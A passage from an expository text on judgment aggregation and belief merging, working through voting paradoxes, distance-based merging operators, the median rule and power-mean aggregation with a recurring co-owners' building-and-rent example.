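| 0.26 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 10 | 24 | 31 | 37 | 54 |
| 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 10 | 21 | 24 | 23 | 19 |
| 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.05 | 13 | 30 | 24 | 8 | under 1 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.01 | 22 | 62 | 98 | about 100 | about 100 |

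In large groups, a very small difference in members' chance of accepting a premise can determine whether voting produces a contradiction. In the second row, a member has a 51% chance of accepting each premise but only a 26% chance of accepting both, so a contradiction becomes almost certain as the group grows. In the third row, the chance of accepting Q is 49%, so a majority for Q becomes less and less likely as the group grows, and the probability of a contradiction falls towards zero.

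List also considered members who are trying to get the facts right. Suppose both premises are true, and each member has a 60% chance of being right about each, independently. About 60% of a large group will accept each premise, but only 36% will accept both. As the group grows, the probability of a contradiction tends to 1 if members' accuracy is between 50% and about 71% (the square root of one half). The upper limit rises with the number of premises, reaching about 93% for ten. But if at least one premise is false, the probability tends to 0 as long as members do better than chance.

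The weak point of this model, as List points out, is its assumption that a member's judgments on different premises are independent. If everyone who is right about P is also right about Q, no contradiction arises. A person's opinions on different questions tend to be correlated, so the model probably overstates the risk of contradiction for many real groups.

In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) let the probabilities differ between members. An adversary picks each member's probabilities from a permitted range to make a contradiction as likely as possible, and the members then form their views independently. When the conclusion depends on two or more premises, the probability of a contradiction is zero, shrinks exponentially as the group grows, or does not approach zero. It can also shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n for n members, but only when the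 conclusion merely repeats or reverses a single premise. With two premises, the probability shrinks exponentially if each member has a 64% to 70% chance of accepting both. If that chance is between 25% and 32%, and the rest is spread over the other combinations as in their example, the probability does not approach zero however large the group is.

Liu and Xia point to a lack of datasets from real groups, since courts and similar bodies decide rarely and often in private. The best-known figure, which List cites, comes from Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker's study of a 1990 referendum in California. Voters accepted two environmental proposals and rejected a third, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. This shows that a combination can win item by item when hardly anyone supports it as a whole, and a separate vote on that package would probably have failed. The result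 was not a contradiction, however, because no rule linked the three proposals.

### Ways out and what they cost

A group can decide the premises first, voting only on a set of logically independent items and deriving everything else from the results. The court would then find the defendant liable, and the workers would give up a pay rise that all three want to keep. Overriding a unanimous view in this way is more serious when members' goals rest on conflicting beliefs. If the co-owners vote on the three buildings and derive the rent, they get 1111, which raises the rent even though both members with a view on it opposed the increase.

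Voting on the premises has an advantage when there is a fact to get right. If two premises are both true and each member has a 60% chance of judging each one correctly, a large group that votes on the premises will almost certainly reach the correct conclusion, while one that votes on the conclusion will almost certainly get it wrong. If one of the premises is false, voting on the conclusion is at least as likely as voting on the premises to give the right verdict, though possibly for the wrong reasons.

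The members also have to agree on what the premises are. An owner on a tight budget may start from the rent and work out which buildings he can afford, while another starts from the buildings. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) finds no simple fix of this kind for people who vote on whole theories, which already contain everything that follows from them. A goal-and-belief set resembles a theory more than a court case with labelled premises. Members can also exploit the procedure. If judge B wants the defendant to go free, B can pretend to doubt that the contract was valid and so remove the majority for that premise.

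The group can instead vote on the conclusion and leave the premises undecided. This respects what members want done, but it leaves the group with no reasons to give for its decision or apply to the next case. With a set of goals and beliefs, the group would keep the goals and discard the beliefs that explain them.

One compromise is to vote on items one by one and let earlier results settle later ones whenever logic requires it. The outcome can depend on the order. If the co-owners vote on the rent first or second, it stays the same, and they build only the first project they vote on. If they vote on two projects before the rent, they build all three and the rent goes up. The possible results are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 1111, where the first three digits are the projects and the last is the rent increase, so whoever chooses the order can get either answer on any single item.

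Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011) proved in *The Condorcet set* that the results reachable in this way are exactly the consistent sets that cannot be changed to agree with the majority on another item without losing agreement on an item where they already match it. They regard all of these sets as defensible readings of what the majority wants. This makes majority rule coherent but does not give the group a decision.

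If the largest minimally inconsistent set has k statements, a group can avoid contradictions by accepting only statements that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. If all k statements in such a set passed, fewer than 1/k of the members would reject each one. Those who rejected at least one would then be less than the whole group, so someone would have to accept all k, which no consistent person can do. For A, B and C, support must exceed two thirds, and nothing passes.

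If the co-owners need three votes out of four to decide an item, the court and the car park pass, while the pool and the rent remain undecided. But a court and a car park together require a rent increase, so the group must either ignore this consequence of its decisions or accept an increase that nobody voted for.

**Leaving items open.** More generally, a group can give up completeness and leave items open where its members disagree too much. The extreme case is to require unanimity, which would leave the co-owners accepting nothing. List and Pettit think most groups that worked this way would get nothing done. A theorem also limits the less extreme options. Suppose a group may leave items open but must accept whatever follows from the items it does accept. Then, for the same lists of items as in the stronger theorem, the only rules that satisfy independence and respect for unanimity are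 *oligarchies*, in which the group accepts exactly what every member of some fixed subgroup accepts. The subgroup may be one person, who is then a dictator, or the whole group, in which case the rule is unanimity.

Majority voting on each item gives consistent results if the members' views fit certain patterns. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) gives one such condition, similar to single-peaked rankings. It requires that the members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every item, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent if that person's answers are.

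A, B and C cannot line up like this. Their answers on P and Q separately would put A between the other two, but their answers on the combined claim "P and Q" would put A at one end. The co-owners can line up, in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, but their votes still produced a contradiction. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when everyone's answers are complete and consistent. Discussion may bring a group closer to such a pattern, but this is not guaranteed.

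A group could also appoint someone to settle contradictions when they arise. Many companies do roughly this with their directors, though shareholders can revolt. Settling contradictions this way is quick, but it gives one person's views extra weight exactly when the members disagree.

### Judging the set as a whole

All the item-by-item methods discard the links between a member's answers. When the court counts votes on the contract, it ignores that B accepts the contract but rejects the breach. A group can keep this information by giving up independence and choosing among complete sets of answers. It lists every set that the constraint allows, compares each one with every member's whole set, and picks the one that fits best. The result is consistent because every set on the list is consistent, and no one has to decide which items are premises.

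This approach uses distances to define "fits best". Pigozzi brought distance-based rules into judgment aggregation in 2006 from Konieczny and Pino Pérez's work on belief merging. The simplest version, often called the median rule, counts the items on which a candidate set differs from each member's answers and chooses the candidate with the smallest total. For A, B and C, the four consistent candidates are their own three sets and the set that rejects everything. Rejecting everything differs from A's answers on three items and from B's and C's on one each, for a total of five. Each member's own set matches that member exactly and differs from each of the others on two items, for a total of four. The median rule therefore excludes the set that rejects everything and leaves the members' three sets tied.

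Dietrich and List proved that any rule that accepts all consistent profiles and never rewards misreporting must satisfy independence. So if a group gives up independence and judges whole sets instead, a member can sometimes pull the result towards his view on one item by misstating his view on another.

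## Measuring closeness and finding the nearest consistent set

To choose among whole sets, the co-owners need to measure how far each possible outcome is from what each of them wants. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. List every combination that the constraint allows.
2. Measure the distance from each of these combinations to each member's goal-and-belief set.
3. Combine the distances for each combination into one number.
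4. Keep the combination with the smallest number, or all of them if several tie.

### The co-owners' distances

*Hamming distance* is the number of yes/no items on which two combinations differ. For example, 1111 and 0010 differ on the pool, the court and the rent, so their distance is 3. *Drastic distance* is 0 if two combinations are identical and 1 if they differ at all. Konieczny and Pino Pérez require only that a distance be the same in both directions and be zero exactly when the two combinations are identical.

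If a member leaves items open, several combinations satisfy him, and his distance from an outcome is the distance to the nearest of these. Members 1 and 2 accept both 1111 and 1110, so a rent increase never adds to their distance. Member 4 has no view on the pool, so only the court, the car park and the rent count for him. The table gives the Hamming distances for the main candidates:

| Outcome | Meaning | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Total |
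|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | all three projects, higher rent | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0111 | court and car park, higher rent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 0010 | car park alone | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0100 | court alone | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0000 | nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 1110 (forbidden) | all three projects, present rent | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The other seven allowed combinations have totals between 7 and 10. If the owners add up the distances, they build all three projects and pay a higher rent. The forbidden 1110 has a total of 3, so requiring consistency adds 2 to the total distance, one unit each for members 3 and 4. A rule that protects the worst-served member, instead of adding distances, would choose a different combination.

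With drastic distance, the total is the number of members who do not get everything they asked for. The total is two for 1111, three for 0000 and four for every other allowed outcome. 1111 still wins, but this measure gives the same total to a car park at the present rent and a rent increase with nothing built.

The compiler could also have corrected member 3's belief that a single building would raise the rent, so that he accepted any one project as readily as none. His distance from 1111 would fall to 3, and his distance from 0010 and 0100 to 0. The totals would then be 4 for 1111 and 5 for the next closest options, so the correction would not change the result.

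Measuring distance to the nearest acceptable combination works less well when someone is undecided between very different things. In an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, Mary wants a small, cheap car that is not German. Peter would take either a small, expensive German car or a big, cheap one that is not German. The usual operators choose a cheap car that is not German and leave its size open, as they would if Peter had never mentioned the German car. If Peter may still settle on the German car, the couple should also consider compromises between it and Mary's choice. *Confluence operators* do this by taking each of Peter's alternatives in turn.

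An older approach pools all the members' statements and looks for the largest consistent selections, but it ignores how many members made each statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of four experts on vaccines, three of whom think that vaccine A works in people over 65 and one of whom thinks it does not. Pooling produces one selection that includes the claim and another that includes its denial, with no reason to prefer either. Adding up the Hamming distances to the experts' views favours accepting the claim, because rejecting it moves the result away from three experts and accepting it moves the result away from only one.

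### What a merging operator has to satisfy

Konieczny and Pino Pérez list nine conditions, or postulates, numbered IC0 to IC8 (IC stands for "integrity constraints"). They protect four things:

- **The constraint and whatever the members agree on (IC0, IC1, IC2).** These are the basic conditions about obeying the constraint, staying consistent, and keeping everything the members hold when nothing conflicts.
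- **Equal treatment (IC3, IC4).** Rewording a set without changing its meaning makes no difference. When two members' sets both obey the constraint, the result is compatible with one of them only if it is also compatible with the other.
- **Agreement between subgroups (IC5, IC6).** If two subgroups merge their views separately and some outcomes are best for both, the whole group chooses exactly those outcomes.
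- **Stability when options disappear (IC7, IC8).** If some of the best outcomes survive a tighter constraint, the group chooses exactly those.

IC4 is the most debatable condition. Suppose member 3, who wants 0000, has to agree with one other owner, who wants exactly 1111. Any outcome goes against one of them on each of the four items, so all twelve allowed outcomes tie with a total of 4. This is impartial, but it doesn't help the two owners choose. Konieczny, Lang and Marquis (2004), in *DA2 merging operators*, concede that the condition can seem very strong, though many useful operators meet it.

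IC7 and IC8 are easier to accept. They require 1111 to remain the best choice if the owners learn that they cannot build the court and car park without the pool. If the council refuses permission for the pool, 1111 is no longer available, so the two conditions don't determine the choice. In that case 0111, 0010 and 0100 tie at 6.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez proved a *representation theorem*, which describes every operator that meets all nine conditions. Each such operator assigns to every profile one ranking of all the combinations, including forbidden ones and with ties permitted, and returns the highest-ranked combinations that the constraint allows. The ranking itself must meet certain conditions:

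- Combinations that satisfy everyone tie for first place, ahead of all the others.
- Profiles with the same meaning have the same ranking.
- For any two members, each combination that satisfies one of them is matched by a combination that satisfies the other and ranks at least as high.
- If two subgroups both rank x at least as high as y, so does the whole group. If one of them ranks x strictly higher, so does the whole group.

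For the co-owners, adding Hamming distances ranks 1110 first with a total of 3, then 0110 with 4, then 1010, 1100 and 1111 with 5. The chairman's rule removes 1110, 0110, 1010 and 1100 without reordering the rest, so 1111 is the closest option left.

The theorem does not include a method for constructing the ranking, but distances provide a convenient one. Any distance gives an operator that meets IC0, IC1, IC2, IC7 and IC8, as long as the number that combines the members' distances is zero only when every member's distance is zero and never falls when one member's distance rises. To meet all nine, the method of combining must also treat members alike, and adding or removing a member who is equally far from two candidates must not change how those candidates compare. Adding the distances meets both conditions, but taking only the largest fails the second, because one very distant member can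 hide differences among the others.

These results allow almost any distance measure. Hamming and drastic distance both satisfy every postulate, so accepting the postulates gives the owners no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Adding distances is counting votes

The median rule, which minimises the total Hamming distance, can also be calculated from each item's net votes, which are the votes for it minus the votes against. The co-owners' net votes are +1 for the pool, +2 for the court, +2 for the car park and −2 for the rent increase. A candidate's score is the sum of the net votes on the items it accepts minus the sum on the items it rejects, and the candidate with the highest score wins. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues use the same sum to measure a population's satisfaction with a set of decisions.

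The forbidden 1110 matches the majority on every item. Reversing the majority on an item adds that item's net vote to the total distance, so accepting the rent increase adds 2 and takes the total from 3 to 5. The owners could instead keep the present rent by dropping two projects, but that adds at least 3. The median rule therefore accepts the rent increase, because it adds the least distance.

When the majority positions on the separate items are consistent with one another, the rule returns them unchanged. Pigozzi (2021), in *Notes to Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, calls this property majority preservation.

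Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, distinguish two purposes the rule might serve. A group may want a compromise that accommodates its members. Each member's distance from the compromise is then the burden it places on them, and it makes sense to add up these burdens. Or the group may want the conclusion an impartial observer would draw from its members' opinions. In that case, a unanimous vote might deserve to outweigh a close one by more than is proportional to its larger majority. The case for the median rule is therefore stronger for a group's goals, which call for a compromise, than for its beliefs, which call for the observer's conclusion.

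### When small majorities give way to large ones

If a group has to overrule some majority, it seems sensible to overrule the smallest. In an example from Nehring and Pivato (2013), *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, 40% of members rank three options a > b > c, 35% rank them b > c > a, and 25% rank them c > a > b. Majorities of 65% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. These preferences form a cycle, so any ranking has to overrule at least one of the majorities. The ranking a > b > c overrules only the 60% majority, so it is the best choice if all three comparisons matter equally.

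*Supermajority efficiency* generalises this idea. For each majority size, a candidate's count is the number of items on which it agrees with a majority at least that large. One candidate dominates another if its count is never lower and is higher for at least one size. A candidate is supermajority efficient if no other allowed candidate dominates it.

By net votes, 1111 dominates every other outcome the co-owners could choose. It agrees with the majority on three items, two of them with net votes of 2, and no other allowed outcome does as well. But this test depends only on the votes for each item, not on who cast them. Member 3 loses on all four items under 1111, and the result would be the same if his losses were spread over several people.

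The test often leaves more than one candidate. In a larger block with the same rule, 40 of the 100 owners want all three projects and accept the higher rent. The other 60 want to keep the present rent, and of these, 36 want only the car park, 12 only the pool and 12 only the court. Majorities then support the pool (52 to 48), the court (52 to 48), the car park (76 to 24) and the present rent (60 to 40), but the rule makes it impossible to satisfy all four. Building everything respects three majorities but overrules the 60 who want the present rent. Building only the car park respects the two largest majorities but overrules the two narrow ones, so neither option dominates the other.

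The group then has to decide how much weight to give larger majorities. The median rule chooses the car park alone, because its total distance is 168, compared with 180 for all three projects. A rule that follows as many majorities as possible, regardless of their size, chooses all three projects. Drastic distance also chooses all three, because that is exactly what 40 owners want, while only 36 want just the car park.

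Nehring and Pivato showed which kinds of problem have only one supermajority efficient answer, apart from ties. These kinds include ranking three options, choosing a committee whose size must lie within limits, and dividing a budget in whole units, but not ranking four or more options or sorting four or more objects into groups. If no item's answer is a fixed linear function of the others, a problem is of this kind exactly when every pair of sets that could be the only two tied for first place under the median rule differs on at most two items.

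They also showed that a rule for settling the remaining cases is an *additive majority rule* if it is supermajority efficient, treats logically unrelated groups of items separately, and does not let a tiny minority do more than break ties. Such a rule converts the net vote on each item into a gain, which rises with the net vote, and chooses the allowed set with the largest total gain. In the median rule, the gain is proportional to the net vote. Other additive rules give large majorities extra weight, and in the extreme case no number of smaller majorities can outweigh a larger one.

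Nehring and Pivato later singled out the median rule. When all items have equal weight and the same condition on linear functions holds for members' possible answers, it is the only rule that meets three requirements:

- It is supermajority efficient even when the group considers several separate problems of the same kind together.
- If two subgroups separately choose some of the same sets, the combined group chooses exactly those sets. This is the same idea as IC5 and IC6.
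- A tiny minority can break ties but not otherwise change the result.

The second requirement is questionable if the aim is to find the truth. One half of a group may be unanimous on an item while the other half is almost evenly split. Even if both halves reach the same overall view, the combined vote is clear but no longer unanimous, and an observer who sees only that vote might reasonably draw a different conclusion.

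### How the list of items changes the result

Konieczny and colleagues warn that Hamming distance is very sensitive to the choice of basic statements. Suppose the co-owners' form asks about both "higher rent" and "higher monthly payments", which are the same thing here. Members 3 and 4's objection to the higher rent in 1111 is now counted twice, so the total for 1111 rises from 5 to 7. The totals for 0010 and 0100 stay at 6, so the owners build a single project and keep the present rent, even though none of them has changed their mind.

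Items that follow from other items have a similar effect. In the earlier example, three workers each reject a different one of the three reasons for buying a safety guard, so all three oppose the purchase. If the list contains only the three reasons, accepting all of them differs from each worker's answers on one item, for a total of 3. Adopting one worker's answers gives a total of 4. The group therefore accepts all three reasons, which commits it to a purchase that every worker opposes. If the purchase itself is added as a fourth item, the total for accepting everything rises to 6, while the total for adopting one worker's answers is still 4, so the group rejects the guard.

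The two fields tend to draw up this list differently. In *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis describe judgment aggregation as working from an agenda of specific issues, which may include conclusions. In belief merging, Hamming distance counts only basic statements. A group that uses the belief merging list should check whether its result contradicts something every member believes.

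Konieczny and Pino Pérez discuss *disjunctive operators*, which avoid such results by choosing only among outcomes that fully satisfy at least one member, if the constraint allows any. This suits some decisions. When doctors recommend different treatments, for example, a patient is probably better off with one treatment than with a mixture. For the co-owners, however, these operators would leave only 1111 and 0000 and exclude the compromises in between.

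Nehring and Pivato show that if the list contains every conceivable proposition about the possible outcomes, any two different outcomes are equally far apart. Hamming distance then amounts to drastic distance, so the outcome with the most exact supporters wins.

### Items that matter more than others

A group can measure the distance between two sets by giving each item a weight and adding up the weights of the items on which the sets differ. In an example from Konieczny and colleagues, witnesses disagree about whether a murderer was a man and whether the murderer had an umbrella. A witness is more likely to be wrong about the umbrella, so a disagreement about the murderer's sex should count for more.

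If the rent has weight w and each building has weight 1, the total for 1111 is 3 + 2w, while the totals for 0010 and 0100 remain 6. The owners build everything if w is below 1.5 and only one project if w is above 1.5. Asking about the rent twice had the same effect as setting w to 2.

The result for judges A, B and C is even more sensitive to the weights. With equal weights, the median rule left their three sets of answers tied. If the verdict counts for slightly less than each of the two underlying questions, A's answers win and the defendant is liable. If it counts for slightly more, B's and C's answers tie for first and the defendant is not liable. Nehring and Pivato consider equal weights quite arbitrary in such cases, because premises and conclusions play different roles. They describe two procedures, deciding the premises first and voting only on the conclusion, as the extremes of a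 range of possible weights.

Their theory takes the weights as given and needs stronger assumptions when they are unequal. For example, if a committee's size must lie between fixed limits and votes on some candidates count for more than votes on others, rules other than the median rule can meet all three requirements.

### Recording which items are in dispute

A total distance doesn't show which items each member objects to. Konieczny and Pino Pérez compare two outcomes that are each at distance 1 from all four members. Every member objects to the same item in one outcome, but each objects to a different item in the other. Any method that uses only the distances must treat these outcomes alike. *Conflict-based operators* can distinguish them because they keep the set of items each member objects to.

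For the co-owners, such a record would show what lies behind the equal distances of 0010 and 0100:

| Outcome | Members 1 and 2 object to | Member 3 objects to | Member 4 objects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | no pool, no court | the car park | no court |
| 0100 | no pool, no car park | the court | no car park |

The record does not break the tie, because three owners miss out on the court in one outcome and the same three miss out on the car park in the other. But the owners can use it to see what they need to discuss. If a public court opened nearby, for example, they would know that the outcome without a court had become easier to accept. To choose automatically, they would still need a rule for comparing lists of disputed items. The rule might have to settle, for instance, whether it is worse to disappoint everyone about one thing or each person about something different.

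### Members who contradict themselves

Suppose member 4 accepts the chairman's rule as one of his own beliefs. He now wants a court, a car park and the present rent, but believes that two projects will raise the rent. No combination satisfies all four statements, so there is no nearest one from which to measure his distance.

The *DA2 operators* of Konieczny and colleagues avoid this problem by combining distances twice. They measure how far an outcome is from each of a member's statements, combine these distances into one for that member, and then combine the members' distances as before. With drastic distance and addition, member 4's distance is the number of his statements that the outcome violates. This is one for 1111, 0111, 0010 and 0100, and two for 0000, as in his column of the table.

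This method can also keep useful information from a member whose views are inconsistent. In one example, a member contradicts himself about the statements a and b but is the only person to mention c, which nobody disputes. Standard operators based on Hamming distance neither accept nor reject c, but a DA2 operator that uses drastic distance and sums the distances at both steps accepts it. The extra step does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

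The drawback is that the result now depends on wording, contrary to IC3. If member 4 asks for "a court and a car park" in one statement instead of two, building nothing violates only one of his statements. Konieczny and colleagues defend this by arguing that separate statements can be separate reasons for the same conclusion. That is plausible for evidence, but with wishes, people can gain by splitting one demand into many.

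There are also more settings to choose. In another example, Konieczny and colleagues tried two distances, two ways of combining a member's statements and three ways of combining the members. The twelve resulting operators gave eight different results for the same four members, ranging from no conclusion to a definite answer on every item.

### Whose distance to use

So far every member's distance has used the same weights, but people may disagree about what counts as a small change. Goertzel suggests combining the members' distance measures too, but this requires a distance between measures. The problem is easier if members differ only in the weights they give to items, since weights are numbers and the group can average them directly.

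How the owners combine their individual weights affects what they build. Suppose members 1 and 2 give the rent a weight of 1, member 3 gives it 3 and member 4 gives it 2, while everyone gives each building a weight of 1. The average weight for the rent is 1.75, which is above 1.5, so the owners build only the court or only the car park. If they use the median instead, the weight is exactly 1.5, and 1111 ties with both of those options.

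They could also measure each member's distance with his own weights. Member 3 would then be at distance 6 from 1111 and member 4 at distance 2, for a total of 8, and the single projects would win with 6. This partly answers Ed Porter's complaint that Goertzel's criteria ignore how much something matters to a minority. It also gives member 3 a reason to claim a weight of 10. Giving every member the same number of points to divide among the items would limit this, because member 3 could then add weight to the rent only by taking it from the buildings.

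## Choosing the average: the total or the worst-served member

Adding up the distances gives the co-owners all three projects and a higher rent (1111), but member 3 loses on all four items. A group that wants to protect its worst-served member has to combine the distances another way.

### Power means

Goertzel's suggestion was a *power mean*. To calculate it, raise each member's distance to a power p, average the results, and take the p-th root:

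((d₁ᵖ + d₂ᵖ + … + dₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes the same way the total does. With p = 2, one distance of 4 counts as much as sixteen distances of 1. As p grows without limit, the power mean approaches the largest distance, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the smallest. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the power mean approaches the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the distances.

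The table applies five exponents to the co-owners' Hamming distances. The lowest number in each column wins.

| Outcome | Distances of members 1 to 4 | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 0, 0, 4, 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.06 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 0111 | 1, 1, 3, 1 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 2.14 | 3 |
| 0010 or 0100 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.71 | 2 |
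| 0000 | 3, 3, 0, 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.35 | 2.58 | 3 |

As p rises from 1 to 2, the owners switch at about p = 1.27 from building everything to building only a court or only a car park. A single project remains better at every higher p. For a fixed group and a positive p, dividing by n and taking the root do not change the order, so we can compare just the sums of the powers. These are 4ᵖ + 1 for building everything (1111) and 2 × 2ᵖ + 2 for each single project. If x = 2ᵖ, the sums are equal when x² − 2x − 1 = 0, so x = 1 + √2 and p is about 1.27.

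Comparing outcomes only by their largest distance is too crude. Five of the allowed outcomes have a largest distance of 2, including 0011, a car park with a rent increase that the chairman's rule does not require. Outcome 0010 would be better for members 3 and 4 and no worse for members 1 and 2. *Leximax* avoids such ties by comparing the largest distances first, then the second largest, and so on. It selects 0010 and 0100.

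In *Beyond IC Postulates*, Haret, Pfandler and Woltran give a case where options tie on total distance. Three reviewers have to choose among three papers and may not accept all of them. Accepting only the first paper leaves every reviewer at distance 1. Accepting the first and one other leaves one reviewer at 0, one at 1 and one at 2. The total is 3 either way. Under leximax, only the first paper is accepted. Under *leximin*, which compares the smallest distances first, two papers are accepted.

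### Distances and similarities need opposite exponents

A high exponent protects the worst-served member only if the numbers being averaged are distances. If they are similarities, the worst-served member has the smallest number, so protecting that member requires a low exponent, which gives small numbers more weight. Goertzel's metric measures distance but his criterion uses average similarity, so anyone who follows his suggestion has to decide which to average.

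Welfare economics works with utilities, where more is better, so its exponents have the same effect as those for similarities. *Optimal Voting* (2026) compares voting rules using the power mean, whose special cases have standard names. An exponent of 1 gives *utilitarian* welfare, 0 gives *Nash* welfare, and minus infinity gives *egalitarian* or *Rawlsian* welfare, which is the utility of the worst-off person. Plus infinity gives *maximax*, the utility of the best-off person, which the paper includes mainly for completeness.

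Confusing the two does the most harm with the geometric mean. A product is zero if any factor is zero, so with distances, any outcome that fully satisfies one member gets a perfect score. In the table, 0000 ties with 1111 at p = 0 because member 3 wants nothing built, and it would still tie if a hundred other owners wanted all three projects.

When the geometric mean is taken over similarities, a single zero works as a veto. Suppose the owners define similarity as four minus the distance. Member 3's similarity to 1111 is then 0, which rules out that plan however many people want it. The other owners have no veto, because each has a view on only three items and so has a similarity of at least 1 to every plan. Any owner with a view on all four items would have a veto.

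The veto also depends on where the scale starts. If similarity is five minus the distance, no member's similarity reaches zero, so no member has a veto. With four people like members 1 and 2 instead of two, the earlier scale selects 0111 and this one selects 1111, although every distance is the same. Distances have a natural zero, where a member has nothing to object to, so averaging distances with an exponent of 1 or more is safer.

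### How many people it takes to outvote one

The co-owners' result at p = 2 looks like protection for member 3, but it depends on the size of the group. Replace members 1 and 2 with m people who want the same things, and keep one member 3 and one member 4. The sums of powers are then

- 4ᵖ + 1 for 1111
- m + 3ᵖ + 1 for 0111
- m × 2ᵖ + 2 for 0010 and 0100

The full plan beats 0111 once m exceeds 4ᵖ − 3ᵖ. The table shows which outcome wins for each m:

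| Rule | Court alone or car park alone | Court and car park, higher rent (0111) | All three projects, higher rent (1111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | m = 1 | never | m = 2 or more |
| p = 2 | up to 2 | 3 to 6 | 8 or more |
| p = 3 | up to 3 | 4 to 36 | 38 or more |
| p = 4 | up to 5 | 6 to 174 | 176 or more |
| p = 10 | up to 57 | 58 to 989,526 | 989,528 or more |
| Leximax | every m | never | never |

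At the missing values (7, 37, 175 and 989,527), 0111 and 1111 tie.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez prove in *Sur la modélisation de la concertation entre agents* that every sum of nth powers is a *majority operator*, a merging operator under which any subgroup gets its way once enough copies of it join the rest of the group. The rest of the group contributes a fixed amount to each outcome's score, while each new copy of the subgroup adds the same advantage to the outcome it prefers, so enough copies outweigh the rest. The definition sets no limit on the number of copies needed, which depends on the exponent. *Propositional belief base merging or how to merge beliefs/goals* (2005) describes the choice of exponent as a way for the user to choose the "consensual level" of a majority operator.

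Leximax is an *arbitration operator*, which favours outcomes in the middle. Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate this with two friends who missed a football match. Tom has heard that the red team played well, so he thinks a red win is most likely, then a draw, then a yellow win. David has heard that the yellow team is set to win the championship, so his order is the reverse. If together they consider a win for either side equally plausible, an arbitration operator must conclude that the match was a draw. Suppose Tom's distances from a red win, a draw and a yellow win are 0, 1 and 2, and David's are 2, 1 and 0. Adding the distances gives 2 for every result, so it does not single out the draw. Adding their squares gives 4, 2 and 4, so the draw has the smallest total.

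An operator can belong to both classes. The arbitration condition only concerns groups of two. With two members and a list of four items, adding cubes is enough to rank outcomes as leximax does, because 4³ = 64 is more than 3³ + 3³ = 54. The sum of cubes therefore meets the arbitration condition on the co-owners' list, but 38 people like member 1 are still enough to impose the full plan on member 3. So an operator labelled "arbitration" can fail to protect a small minority in a large group.

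Konieczny and Pino Pérez also proved that for a group of any fixed size, all sufficiently high exponents give the same result as leximax. When distances are whole numbers up to 4, any exponent above ln n / ln(4/3) is high enough for n members, whatever they want. This threshold is about 4.8 for four people, 16 for a hundred and 48 for a million. No single exponent works for groups of every size unless the group uses drastic distance, which is always 0 or 1 and so doesn't change when raised to a positive power. Everaere, Fellah and colleagues note in *Borda, Cancellation and Belief Merging* that all the usual ways of combining drastic distances give the same operator. With drastic distance, the co-owners build everything at any positive exponent.

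### Two conditions of fairness

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014), in *On Egalitarian Belief Merging*, brought two tests of fairness into belief merging from the economics of inequality.

The *Pigou-Dalton condition* requires a change to rank strictly higher if a worse-served member gains some amount and a better-served member loses the same amount, without the two trading places and without affecting anyone else. Suppose only one owner wants all three projects, so that the group consists of him and members 3 and 4. Replacing 1111 with 0111 takes the pool away from him, which moves him from distance 0 to 1, moves member 3 from 4 to 3, and leaves member 4 at 1. The condition therefore requires 0111 to rank higher. Adding the distances violates it, because the total is 5 either way. Leximax satisfies it, and so does adding the distances raised to any exponent above 1, because taking one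 unit off a large distance lowers the sum by more than adding one unit to a small distance raises it.

*Sen-Hammond equity* requires a new outcome to rank at least as high as the old one if the worse-off of two members gains and remains the worse off, however much the other member loses. On a list of six items, suppose one member is at distance 0 and another at 6, and an alternative puts them at 4 and 5. The first member loses four items and the second gains one. The total rises from 6 to 9 and the sum of squares from 36 to 41, so both of those rules rank the alternative lower, but Sen-Hammond equity requires the group to rank it at least as high.

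Everaere and colleagues proved that leximax is the only way of combining distances that satisfies this condition along with all nine merging postulates, provided that an outcome's score always gets worse when one member's distance rises. Their proof allows distances to take any value, but on a list of only four items, the sum of squares also satisfies the condition, because no transfer between whole numbers from 0 to 4 is lopsided enough to violate it. The condition therefore separates leximax from moderate exponents mainly when the list is long. It is also hard to accept in full, because it would justify a very large sacrifice for a very small gain.

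They then looked for egalitarian rules outside the nine postulates. One minimises the distance of the member in the middle, but this can ignore nearly half the group and even depart from what everyone agrees on. Another, the *cumulative sum*, converts distances into satisfaction scores, sorts them from worst to best, and adds up the running totals, so the worst-served member's score is counted most often. For the co-owners, 0010 gives scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3, with running totals of 2, 4, 7 and 10, which add up to 23. The single projects win, because 0111 gets 22 and 1111 gets 21. This rule meets the Pigou-Dalton condition but not Sen-Hammond equity, and it violates the postulates about agreement between subgroups. It also protects member 3 only weakly, since with three people like members 1 and 2 instead of two, the full plan wins with 36 against 35 and 33.

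### Why power means and not some other formula

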